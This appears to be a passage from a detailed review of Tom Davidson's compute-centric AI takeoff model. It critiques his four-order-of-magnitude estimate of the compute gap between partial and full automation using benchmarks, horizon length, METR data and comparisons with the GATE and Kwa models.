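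normalised score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (maximum accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

He then plotted the scores in each category against the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. He used published scaling laws to estimate roughly how much compute it would take to lower the loss further. He extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He thought the straight lines would probably reach scores above 90% too early, while the S-shaped curves were more likely to be too pessimistic.

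Davidson read the gap off these graphs as the distance between the compute at which the first benchmark passes 90% and the compute at which the last one does. He then adjusted it:

| Step | Resulting gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from first to last benchmark | 4 to 5 orders | extrapolation from eight models |
| Leave out text completion, which is nearly the same as GPT's training task | about 4 orders | the same extrapolation |
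| Allow for better scaling | about 3 orders | judgement |
| Allow for the greater variety of economic tasks | about 5 orders | judgement |

Even the distance in the first row is mostly a forecast. Finnveden expected that another hundredfold increase in compute would leave many of the benchmarks unbeaten, and he called the important predictions "quite shaky". Both versions leave out the hardest benchmark, ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool the latest language model. GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it, so including it would have widened the range.

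The reduction for better scaling is sound in principle, because models trained by the Chinchilla rule reach a given loss with less compute, and the distance between two levels of loss therefore covers fewer orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction is a guess, though. When a commenter tried to redo the projection with the new rule in 2022, Finnveden replied that the old and new laws measured loss too differently for a direct conversion.

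Davidson adds two orders of magnitude because researchers choose benchmarks that suit current models. Tests that every model passes, or that every model fails, are of little use, so the tests researchers keep vary less in difficulty than ordinary work does. Finnveden also thought this selection partly explained why GPT-3's results were so similar across categories. But he saw that selection could eventually have the opposite effect. If researchers keep removing the questions that models can answer, benchmarks will come to consist of odd puzzles that rarely matter in real work, and the hardest benchmark could then be harder than anything people are paid to do.

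Part of the increase would follow from counting more tasks, even if their difficulty varied no more. Suppose difficulty, in orders of magnitude, follows a bell curve. Ten tasks picked at random span about three standard deviations on average, so a range of three orders among ten categories suggests a standard deviation of about one order. The distance from the 20th percentile to the hardest of 1,000 such tasks is then about four orders. Economic tasks would have to vary somewhat more in difficulty than language benchmarks to reach Davidson's five, which seems likely because many economic tasks involve more than language.

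The reviewer wanted Davidson to rely more on comparisons between tasks and found the benchmark figure particularly compelling, though only as a lower bound.

### How the extrapolation has fared

In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden added Google's PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, to his graph. PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the trend. Its scores were on trend for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, above it for SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and below it for text completion, pronoun puzzles and factual questions. Finnveden gave little importance to the average because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also thought two years of better algorithms should have lifted PaLM above the trend, which makes its result look slightly disappointing. GPT-4's average was also close to the trend in 2023, but OpenAI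 had published comparable scores for only four of the benchmarks.

The trend has therefore held up well for the average, but the gap depends on how far apart the individual benchmarks are. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested this kind of forecast on past data and found that compute predicts overall performance moderately well and individual tasks less well. Davidson's estimate of four to five orders of magnitude is the difference between two individual forecasts, so errors in either one affect it. PaLM also made impressive gains on ANLI, the benchmark that had looked too hard to extrapolate, so a task that seems much harder than the others may be one on which models have not started to improve yet.

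### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson's second comparison uses two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, has 139 million parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, has 117 million. Davidson estimates that AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10^19, a little over four orders of magnitude less.

AlphaStar learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and gets rewarded for good results. Davidson thinks its training took more compute partly because the effect of a move may only show much later in a game, the feedback was noisier, and AlphaStar had to play against a whole league of other versions of itself. He believes that reinforcement learning generally takes several orders of magnitude more compute than training a language model of the same size, but he left it to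 others to check this on more systems. If some jobs need reinforcement learning and others don't, the gap would be more than four orders of magnitude. The reviewer pointed out that this could add to the differences among language tasks, which would make the gap between the easiest language task and the hardest task that needs reinforcement learning more than eight orders of magnitude.

This comparison matches the two systems by size, but a task's height on the map depends on how much compute it takes to do it well. AlphaStar played StarCraft at a high professional level, while GPT-1 wrote far below a professional level. PaLM, which was much better at language, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 15 times as much as AlphaStar, and Davidson still thought that the AI of its time could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. Professional-level work could easily turn out to need more compute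 in language than in StarCraft.

Developers also now combine the two methods, training a model on text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, developers now make extensive use of tasks that a computer can grade. The reviewer's eight orders of magnitude would require valuable tasks for which a model gets almost no benefit from what it has learned from text.

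### Horizon length

The largest single figure comes from an idea in Cotra's Bio Anchors report. A task's horizon length is the amount of data a model has to process to find out whether a change to it has helped. A language model can tell this from a single word or part of a word, which Finnveden equates to about a quarter of a second of human reading. Someone learning to run a company may wait months to find out whether a decision was a good one. In Cotra's model, compute rises in proportion to this delay:

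training compute = compute per second of experience × number of samples × seconds of experience per sample

If two tasks need models of the same size and the same number of samples, the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their horizon lengths. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year increases compute by 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson suspects that the easiest valuable tasks need a horizon longer than a second and that full automation needs one shorter than a year. His "extremely tentative" estimate is a little over five orders of magnitude, which corresponds to going from ten seconds to a month.

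Neither end point is based on data. The same calculation gives just under four orders of magnitude if the longest horizon full automation needs is a day, and about 2.6 if it is an hour. Davidson calls the usefulness of the concept debatable, and Finnveden wasn't sure it was coherent.

Later progress counts against the strictest version of the idea. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is different from horizon length. It is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-2's was around a second. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, is almost five hours, with a range from under two hours to more than 20. Most of these models' training consisted of predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon length possible. Skills learned from quick feedback have therefore carried over to tasks that take people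 hours, at least in software. It is less clear that they will carry over to running a company, because METR's tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a manager.

### Uneven ability in 2025 and 2026

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses newer data to compare kinds of work more directly. It estimates how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take people, then uses AI systems' published scores to work out each system's time horizon. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

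METR puts computer use about two years behind software and reasoning. In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade. At that pace, a two-year lag corresponds to about two orders of magnitude of effective compute. This conversion is rough, and some of the lag may have had a simple cause. On one computer-use benchmark, the creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

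The benchmarks also leave out much of the work people do. METR notes that they hardly cover the main skills of managers and nurses, who hold two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States. In January 2026 it estimated that another Claude model had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. That range is in task length, but it may span a similar number of orders of magnitude in effective compute. A tenfold increase in horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year at four months each, and effective compute grows about tenfold in a year.

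Tasks that consist mostly of text seem to be much more even in difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept the result without changes. The models succeeded about 60% of the time, and their success rate was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide, because AI was improving on short and long tasks together. In the alternative, which they call crashing waves, AI would go from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time.

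Their figures imply that the tasks are close together in the effective compute they require. New models took 2.7 months to become as reliable on tasks of a given length as earlier models were on tasks half as long. Five minutes and 24 hours are about eight doublings apart, so at that pace models reach a given success rate on day-long tasks less than two years after reaching it on five-minute ones. The gap between occupations was also about two years of progress. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, and the best models were gaining eight to ten points a year. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, both gaps are again about two orders of magnitude.

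Mertens and colleagues chose their tasks in a way that leaves out the ones hardest for AI. They used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a language model would save on each task, kept only tasks with an estimated saving of at least 10%, and excluded purely physical work. The high score for repair, for instance, covers only the parts of the job that a language model can help with. Averages can also hide differences between tasks. A 60% success rate could mean that AI does every task correctly six times in ten, or that it always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four. The gap between partial and full automation could be much wider in the second case.

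Results on business problems look similarly even. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three leading models on 615 questions from business cases. Average scores ranged from 70.9% for identifying business opportunities to the maximum for well-defined analysis. There were only 43 questions on which all three models scored 70% or less.

### One water level and an uneven landscape

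Some researchers have looked for unevenness by checking whether the same models do well on every test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explains 79.4% of the variation in scores between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The last paper gives 40 to 60% as the usual range for people, so by this measure AI models fit a single scale of ability better than people do.

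These results are compatible with a very wide gap. Suppose that a model always needs 10,000 times as much compute to get a given score on test B as on test A. Models with more compute do better on both tests, so scores on the two can be closely correlated despite the difference in difficulty. In Moravec's picture, a strong common factor means that the water is at much the same level everywhere, but the land may still vary in height.

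Models' abilities may also have become more uneven across tasks. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, in which the common factor's share of the variation in scores fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared. Gains in reasoning came at the expense of performance on tests of execution. If developers can choose which abilities to improve, a training run's total compute is a poorer guide to which tasks the resulting model can do.

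### Why jobs are hard to automate in part

Comparative advantage is a reason to expect a wide gap, because AI can start with the easy tasks. Davidson's slides list the variety of economic tasks among the arguments for a gap of four to eight orders of magnitude. They also list an argument for one to two orders, based on the difficulty of automating just 20% of a job in practice. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and employers have arranged the work for one person who knows the whole context. An AI that can write a presentation from a neatly formatted plan is of little use if preparing the plan takes as long as writing the presentation.

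Davidson illustrates the problem with a toy example of 100 small tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, so different jobs have most of their tasks in common. Using AI for part of a job is practical only once it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. AI masters the 100 tasks one at a time, in random order.

When AI can do *n* of the 100 tasks, it can do about 0.9*n* of the 90 in a given job. Partial automation therefore begins at about

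0.9n = 80, or n ≈ 89

No job can reach this point before AI has mastered 80 tasks. Every job reaches it by the time AI has mastered 90, because only ten tasks lie outside any one job. Nine in ten jobs can't be fully automated until AI masters the last task. Employers would have almost no use for AI until it had mastered more than four fifths of the tasks, and soon afterwards it could do nearly all of them.

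Davidson's requirement that adapting the work be quick and profitable greatly narrows the gap. In the toy case, an AI that has mastered 20 tasks doesn't count as a 20%-AI, because nobody could use it profitably. It would have to master roughly 89 tasks to count. If going from 20 tasks to 100 takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute, spread evenly across the tasks, only about half an order of magnitude remains after the 89th. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the last few tasks are further apart and about 1.5 orders of magnitude remain.

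The result depends on the numbers Davidson chose. If using AI for part of a job became practical at 40 tasks out of 90, partial automation would begin when AI had mastered about 44 of the 100. The jobs are also more alike than real ones because they share most of their tasks. A translator's work is mostly tasks that suit language models and a nurse's isn't, so employers could automate much of the translator's job long before the nurse's.

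In Davidson's parallel with agriculture since 1700, by contrast, partial automation came long before full automation. Farmers had three centuries to reorganise their work around machines, and the toy case includes no such reorganisation. In his January post, Davidson suggests that AI could likewise take over 20% of today's tasks over several decades, which people might experience as ordinary progress.

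Which pattern applies depends on how much time firms have to reorganise, which makes the argument partly circular. A narrow gap leads to a short takeoff, which leaves firms too little time to reorganise and so keeps the gap narrow. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the simple takeoff formula gives about 17 years. That is long enough for a good deal of reorganisation, which would make it easier to use AI for parts of jobs early on and so keep the gap wide. Both outcomes are self-consistent. Davidson responds that in his model AI crosses even a large gap in less than 20 years, while restructuring normally takes decades. However, AI might speed up the restructuring, or let firms replace a whole way of working with one that needs different tasks.

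The reviewer objected to representing these delays by a smaller gap at all. The delays and a smaller gap both shorten takeoff, but progress could follow a very different course in each case. For example, if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that this delay would shrink towards zero or to put the delays into the model directly.

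Recent evidence confirms that good performance on separate tasks doesn't easily turn into automated jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of finished work for 44 occupations. But METR compares models to a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's context. It adds that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve that person's work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

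Employers also have to know which tasks to hand over, and an AI that is good on average can still be hard to use if nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that how people divide, coordinate and supervise work inside organisations adds difficulty that existing benchmarks cover poorly. This difficulty would delay 20%-AI, as Davidson expects, and so narrow the gap. But if coordinating and supervising are among the hardest tasks for AI, they also raise the compute needed for 100%-AI and could widen the gap overall.

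## How the separate estimates became four orders of magnitude

Davidson had to turn these conflicting estimates into one number for his model. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he lists eight factors, draws a tentative conclusion from each, and weights each from 1 to 5 by how much he relies on it.

| Factor | What Davidson concludes about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for 100%-AI | a low requirement limits how wide the gap can be | 5 |
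| Abilities of the best current AI | no figure; limits how low the start point can be | 3 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 orders | 2 (more if 100%-AI needs a lot of compute) |
| Differences between domains | more than 3 orders, best guess about 5, about 8 plausible | 4 |
| Differences within one domain | more than 4 orders, best guess about 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | best guess about 3 orders, about 1 plausible | 2 |
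| Human brains | best guess 2 to 3 orders, about 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | smaller, by an unstated amount | 4 |

His best guess of about four orders of magnitude comes right after this table. According to a footnote, he based it partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of the table.

### The weighted average

Averaging the table as printed gives nearly the same result. The calculation below is not Davidson's own. It covers the five factors that have a number, with 5 orders for horizon length, where he gives only a lower limit, and 2.5 for human brains, the middle of his range:

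(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) / (2 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3) = 58.5 / 14 ≈ 4.2

Equal weights would give 4.1, so the exact weights hardly matter compared with the balance between two groups of evidence. Horizon length and the two comparisons of domains come from machine learning, and each has a value of 5. The comparisons of animal and human brains average 2.7. In the toy model, Davidson assumes that effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without help from AI. At that rate, takeoff would last ten years based on the machine-learning evidence alone and about five based on the brain evidence alone.

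None of the five factors has a best guess of four orders. Averaging makes sense if both groups of evidence measure the same distance with random errors, because the errors then partly cancel out. But the two groups disagree because comparisons of brains put ability on a single scale, while most of the machine-learning evidence concerns how much AI's ability varies from task to task. If AI is as uneven as that evidence suggests, the gap may be about five orders, and if it isn't, the gap may be under three. Four would then be less likely than either. Someone who sees the evidence this way might prefer the weighted median, which is five orders because the machine-learning factors have nine of the 14 points of weight.

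The average also leaves out 12 of the 26 points of weight in the table, because they belong to factors without a number. Practical barriers to partial automation have a weight of 4, as much as differences between domains. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a range for such arguments with a middle value of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Including the barriers at that value would lower the average to 3.6. The slides give a median of three to four orders, and 3.5 in the conclusions. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the slides list the arguments without weighting them.

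### Comparative advantage counted more than once

The five numbers are less independent than they look, because Davidson raised several of them for the same reason. To allow for comparative advantage, the *Takeoff speeds report* raises its estimate for single domains to 5 orders of magnitude, from one for Go and four for language models, and its estimate for human brains from one order to two or three. But comparative advantage already has its own row in the table, "differences between domains", with a weight of 4. Horizon length also overlaps with that row, since Davidson lists it among the causes of AI's uneven ability.

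Without these adjustments, the weighted average falls from 4.2 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. This lower average uses 2.5 orders for single domains, halfway between the figures for Go and language models; 1.5 for animals, from the chimpanzee comparison, which Davidson finds more plausible than the rat comparison; and 1 for human brains.

That would be too low an estimate of the gap, because skill at Go and the difference between two people's IQs cover much less than the whole economy. But Davidson had to guess how large the upward adjustments should be, and they account for roughly one of his four orders of magnitude.

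### Averages and lower bounds

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought this evidence should not be averaged. He regarded the comparisons of brains as lower bounds, since they leave out AI's uneven abilities, so he would roughly take the larger bound. Similarly, if one survey shows that a mountain is at least 1,000 metres high and another shows that it is at least 3,000, then the mountain is at least 3,000 metres high.

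The size of the gap depends on which bounds one accepts. Davidson's table gives lower bounds of 3 orders of magnitude for differences between domains, 4 for differences within a domain and 5 for horizon length. If one accepts the largest, the gap is wider than five orders and takeoff in the toy model takes longer than ten years. But the reviewer rejects most of the evidence from single domains, and Davidson puts little trust in horizon length. Without those two bounds, the largest lower bound is 3 orders, which is compatible with Davidson's best guess. The reviewer's own bound could exceed eight orders if the differences among language tasks and the extra compute for reinforcement learning are additive.

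Taking the largest bound can overstate the gap because these bounds are rough estimates. If five estimates of the same quantity have independent errors, typically of about one order of magnitude, the largest will on average be about 1.2 orders too high. Some of the supposed lower bounds may also be too high to be lower bounds. The human-brain calculation squares brain size, which the reviewer himself considered unjustified. The benchmark figure covers the full range from the easiest benchmark to the hardest, whereas Davidson's gap starts only once AI can do a fifth of all tasks.

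Davidson can also reply that he averaged his best guesses, which he had already raised above the lower bounds. That makes the average defensible, but the result then depends on how well he chose those adjustments.

The table below compares these methods. Except for Davidson's best guess, the combinations are calculated from his and the reviewer's figures. The years assume constant growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, although average growth in the toy model is somewhat higher for small gaps.

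| Way of combining the evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Takeoff without AI automation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain evidence alone | 2.7 | about 5 years |
| Weighted average without the adjustments for comparative advantage | 3.1 | about 6 years |
| Weighted average with practical barriers counted as 1.5 orders | 3.6 | about 7 years |
| Davidson's best guess | 4 | 8 years |
| Weighted average of the five numerical factors | 4.2 | about 8 years |
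| Machine-learning evidence alone, or the weighted median | 5 | 10 years |
| Largest lower limit in Davidson's table | more than 5 | more than 10 years |
| Language and reinforcement-learning differences added together | more than 8 | more than 16 years |

The reviewer thought Davidson might be underestimating the gap, if a model of this kind applies at all. But he did not expect a slow takeoff. He saw a good chance that some new algorithmic trick would bring full automation within the decade, by a route the model can't represent.

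### How the compute for full automation limits the gap

The factor with the highest weight, the compute needed for 100%-AI, plays no part in the four orders. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives four as his best guess before taking that factor into account. The factor only sets a ceiling on the gap:

largest possible gap = compute for 100%-AI / compute in the largest training run

Davidson's figures of 10^36 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP differ by a factor of about 3.3 × 10^11, or 11.5 orders of magnitude. He rounds this to 12 in the full report, but in the published summary he uses the same two figures and says the gap must be "<7.5 OOMs".

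The bound of 7.5 orders is a mistake, as Davidson's next step confirms. He says the limitations of current AI "tighten this bound", because even a training run of 10^27 FLOP would probably not produce 20%-AI. But the new bound is nine orders, which is looser than 7.5. A bound of 7.5 orders would be right if 100%-AI needed 10^32 FLOP, or if 20%-AI needed at least 3 × 10^28. The second figure appears in the full report, so the 7.5 may have come from it. The mistake doesn't affect the best guess, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly rule out a gap of eight orders, which Davidson considers plausible.

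The limits of 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP are rough. Davidson based the lower one on papers about scaling and on his experience using GPT-2 and GPT-3. He extrapolated the higher one in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Market estimates suggested that the economic value of AI was doubling about every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. If AI could already add $500 billion a year, about 1% of the value of all cognitive tasks, that value would have to double a little over four times to reach 20%. At one order of magnitude of compute per doubling, 20%-AI would take more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

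The $500 billion starting figure is high, since the market estimates Davidson cites are between $10 billion and $100 billion. Starting from $50 billion, the same method puts 20%-AI at about 10^32 FLOP, which matches his best guess. Starting from $10 billion puts it at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP and leaves a gap of only 1.5 orders of magnitude. The match therefore only weakly supports his guess, particularly as Davidson says he doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are.

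At 10^36 FLOP the ceiling is so high that it hardly restricts the gap. It matters much more if 100%-AI is easier to train, and Davidson changes his best guess accordingly:

| Compute for 100%-AI (2020-FLOP) | Ceiling on the gap | Davidson's best guess | Implied compute for 20%-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 5.5 orders | 2 to 3 orders | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| 10^36 | 11.5 orders | about 4 orders | about 10^32 |
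| 10^38 | 13.5 orders | 5 to 6 orders | 10^32 to 10^33 |

From the first row to the second, the requirement for 100%-AI rises by six orders of magnitude, but most of that increase also applies to 20%-AI, so the gap widens by only about 1.5 orders. From the second row to the third, most of the increase applies only to 100%-AI. Davidson's reason is that a requirement as high as 10^38 probably means that some tasks need very long-horizon training, while short-horizon training could still produce AI of great economic value.

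A person's estimate of the gap therefore depends partly on how close they think full automation is. The slides list "We're close to training AGI!" as an argument for a small gap and "We're far from training AGI!" as an argument for a big one.

The same ceiling lowers the gap in the Monte Carlo simulation. As Davidson explains in the summary, half of the initial draws for each input fall above his best guess and half below it, so the median gap starts at four orders of magnitude. Some combinations of draws imply that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. For instance, if 100%-AI needs 10^30 FLOP and the gap is six orders, 20%-AI needs only 10^24 FLOP, less than Google had used to train PaLM. The simulation rejects such combinations and draws again, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders.

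The simulation redraws every input except the compute required for 100%-AI. Cotra's Bio Anchors report had already reduced the probability of very low compute requirements because AI seemed far from that level, and Davidson didn't want to count the same evidence twice. As a result, much of the correction has to come from changes to the gap. Davidson's headline forecast of a three-year takeoff corresponds to a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,000, which is only a fifth of the 10,000 he gives as his best guess.

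### What Davidson measured, derived and judged

The table below sorts the inputs to the estimate by where they come from. "Measured" includes published estimates of things that already existed, such as the compute used in a past training run. "Derived by assumption" means a figure follows from others only if an untested premise holds. "Chosen by judgement" covers the numbers and other choices that Davidson made without a calculation to determine them.

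| Part of the estimate | Measured | Derived by assumption | Chosen by judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start point | none | none | 20% of tasks |
| Compute for 100%-AI | largest training run, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP for AI that transforms the economy, from Bio Anchors | ten times more for 100%-AI |
| Abilities of current AI | rough estimates of the AI market | AI can do less than 1% of tasks; 20%-AI needs more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 20%-AI needs more than 10^27 FLOP |
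| Horizon length | none | compute rises in proportion to horizon length | horizons from ten seconds to a month |
| Language benchmarks | scores of eight models | 4 to 5 orders between the first and last benchmark | leaving out text completion; one order less for better scaling; two more for the variety of economic tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | compute for AlphaStar and GPT-1 | a similar difference between other systems of equal size | how far valuable tasks will need it |
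| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | about 100 times more training compute | none | threefold gain from algorithms; two more jumps of the same size; one order less for better scaling |
| Go | ratings of players; AlphaGo Zero's results | 300 to 700 Elo per doubling across the whole range | starting a little below professional level |
| Animal brains | numbers of neurons and synapses | training compute rises with the square of brain size, or with lifetime learning | allowance for better "software"; which animal could do a fifth of tasks |
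| Human brains | correlation between brain size and IQ | 4.5 points per 10%; the same gain for AI; the trend continues to a tenfold increase | the range from IQ 45 to 155 |
| Practical barriers | none | partial automation becomes practical only shortly before full automation | the numbers in the toy example; how much to reduce the gap |
| Combining the evidence | none | none | allowances for comparative advantage; the weights; four orders; the range from one to eight |

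Even the figures in the measured column vary in quality. Davidson read AlphaStar's training compute off a chart by eye, whereas the brain-size correlations come from studies of thousands of people.

Every row has an entry in the last column, and better measurements of the same kind would not have removed most of these entries. When Davidson wrote, nobody could measure the compute needed for 20%-AI or 100%-AI, because neither existed. Each argument therefore needs a stand-in for 20%-AI, such as a chimpanzee, a person with an IQ of 45 or a language model some way beyond GPT-3. Studies can show how IQ varies with brain size or how Elo varies with compute, but they don't show which IQ or Elo rating corresponds to a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

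Some of the judgements are large compared with the result. The two orders of magnitude that Davidson adds to the benchmark estimate are half the size of his final best guess. He could have added one or three without contradicting any measurement in the table.

### Whether expectations shaped the number

An estimate that depends on so many judgements can drift towards what its author already expects. In a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that every forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is "based on vibes". In his account, if a model with many adjustable numbers gives an absurd date, the forecaster keeps revising some of them, not necessarily consciously, until the date looks sensible. Davidson's median date of 2043 for full automation fitted the expectations of the time very well, though Alexander allowed that the model might simply be good.

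He was "less cynical" about the length of takeoff. He thought Davidson had no existing expectations to match, and the forecast of three years from 20% to 100% sounded so strange to him that tuning seemed unlikely.

This is only partly reassuring. In the same post, Alexander describes a long dispute between people at Open Philanthropy, who expected a gradual takeoff, and people at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected a sudden one. Forecasters did have strong expectations about takeoff, but there was no single figure to aim for. The gap also affects the date of full automation, and Alexander thought there was a common expectation about that date. If the compute for 100%-AI is fixed, a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier, so someone adjusting the model to produce a popular date could change the gap as a side effect.

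There is no direct sign that Davidson let prior expectations influence his result. He had little room to do so through the weights, because any weighted average of his five numbers falls between 2.5 and 5. He had more room when adjusting the separate estimates, and readers can't tell from the results whether his expectations influenced those adjustments.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggested running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. He admitted that the inputs had probably been partly fitted to that decade. Even a test without this problem would reveal little about the gap, because automation remained far below 20% of tasks throughout the period. He also asked Davidson for surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027, which would make it harder to tune the model afterwards.

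Alexander called the considerations behind the gap "hand-wavy" and every number in the model "at best an educated guess". He proposed taking a result seriously if it changes little when the inputs vary over a plausible range. Most of the settings he tried moved the dates but didn't remove the acceleration in AI progress, so by his test the acceleration should be taken more seriously than any particular number of years.

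In his January post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson described his probabilities for the length of takeoff as "still very much in flux" and "not robust". In the full report he calls the gap "very important but very uncertain" and says he wouldn't be surprised if it were one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) or eight (a factor of 100 million).

Davidson doesn't consider all of that range equally likely. In the summary, he says that a gap below about two orders of magnitude would fit badly with how AI improves with compute and with AI's uneven abilities, as would a gap much above five with the evidence from human and chimpanzee brains. Even between two and five orders, takeoff in the toy model takes anywhere from two or three years to ten.

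## How other models measure the distance to full automation

Davidson put the gap between AI that can do some work and AI that can do all of it at four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Other modellers have since measured the gap by the share of tasks AI can do, the length of those tasks, or the difference between a typical professional and the best one. Where their figures can be converted into orders of magnitude, their central estimates are mostly somewhat larger than Davidson's, but they rest on little more data than his did.

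### A straight line through the economy

The closest relative of Davidson's model is GATE, which Epoch AI built to simulate how automation affects the whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), the paper that documents it, Epoch adopts Davidson's "FLOP gap" by name. Let f₀ be the share of tasks that machines have already automated, T the effective compute that full automation requires, and C₀ the compute at which the share starts to rise. For a system with compute C between C₀ and T:

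share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

In this model, the denominator is the effective-compute gap between partial and full automation. Each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks, whereas in Davidson's model that share grows as full automation approaches.

Epoch sets the gap indirectly, as a fraction of the distance still to go in 2025. With its default values, the conversion takes four steps:

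1. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a rough central estimate from Cotra's Bio Anchors report.
2. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, which leaves 10.8 orders of magnitude to go.
3. The gap is 0.55 of that distance, or 5.9 orders.
4. The line starts at 10% of tasks, so the stretch from 20% to 100% is eight ninths of the gap, or 5.3 orders.

The paper is inconsistent about two of these steps. One heading gives 0.52 instead of 0.55, and one formula measures the gap from 20% of tasks, which would make the last step unnecessary. GATE's 10% also refers to work that computers had taken over by 2025, while Davidson counts only tasks people were still paid for in 2020. Automating a fifth of the remaining tasks would bring the total to 28% on GATE's scale, about 4.8 orders of magnitude from full automation. Depending on these choices, GATE's gap is between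 4.5 and 5.9 orders of magnitude, which gives a takeoff of roughly 9 to 12 years in Davidson's toy model instead of 7.5.

Epoch says it has only "weak evidence" for the fraction. It reasoned that AI might start to automate a substantial share of work within about a decade. It expected compute to grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, to about 10^30.5 FLOP, which is six orders short of 10^36.5. The size of GATE's gap therefore depends on a forecast of when substantial automation will begin, and Davidson's report is one of the sources for that forecast. For the low end of the range, Epoch supposed that two orders of magnitude could take AI from having an insignificant effect to automating half the economy. Doubling this for the whole economy gives a lower limit of four orders, which is roughly Davidson's best guess. The upper limit is about nine orders.

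Different units may explain part of the disagreement. Cotra's estimate refers to 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute from 2025, and Epoch describes no correction for the progress in between. At the rate Epoch cites for algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, five years amount to two orders. Lowering the requirement for full automation by two orders would reduce GATE's gap to between four and five orders, depending on whether the fraction or the starting point stays fixed.

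In GATE, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the system. By default, five orders of magnitude more running compute can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. An AI company could therefore automate the hardest tasks early, at a high price, so the distance in training compute alone could be well below the gap. Davidson's definition doesn't specify how much running compute a system may use, only that adapting work to the system must be profitable.

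### An S-curve that never reaches 100%

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a much smaller model of how AI will automate its own research and development. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he has the share of tasks rise along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

share automated = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)))

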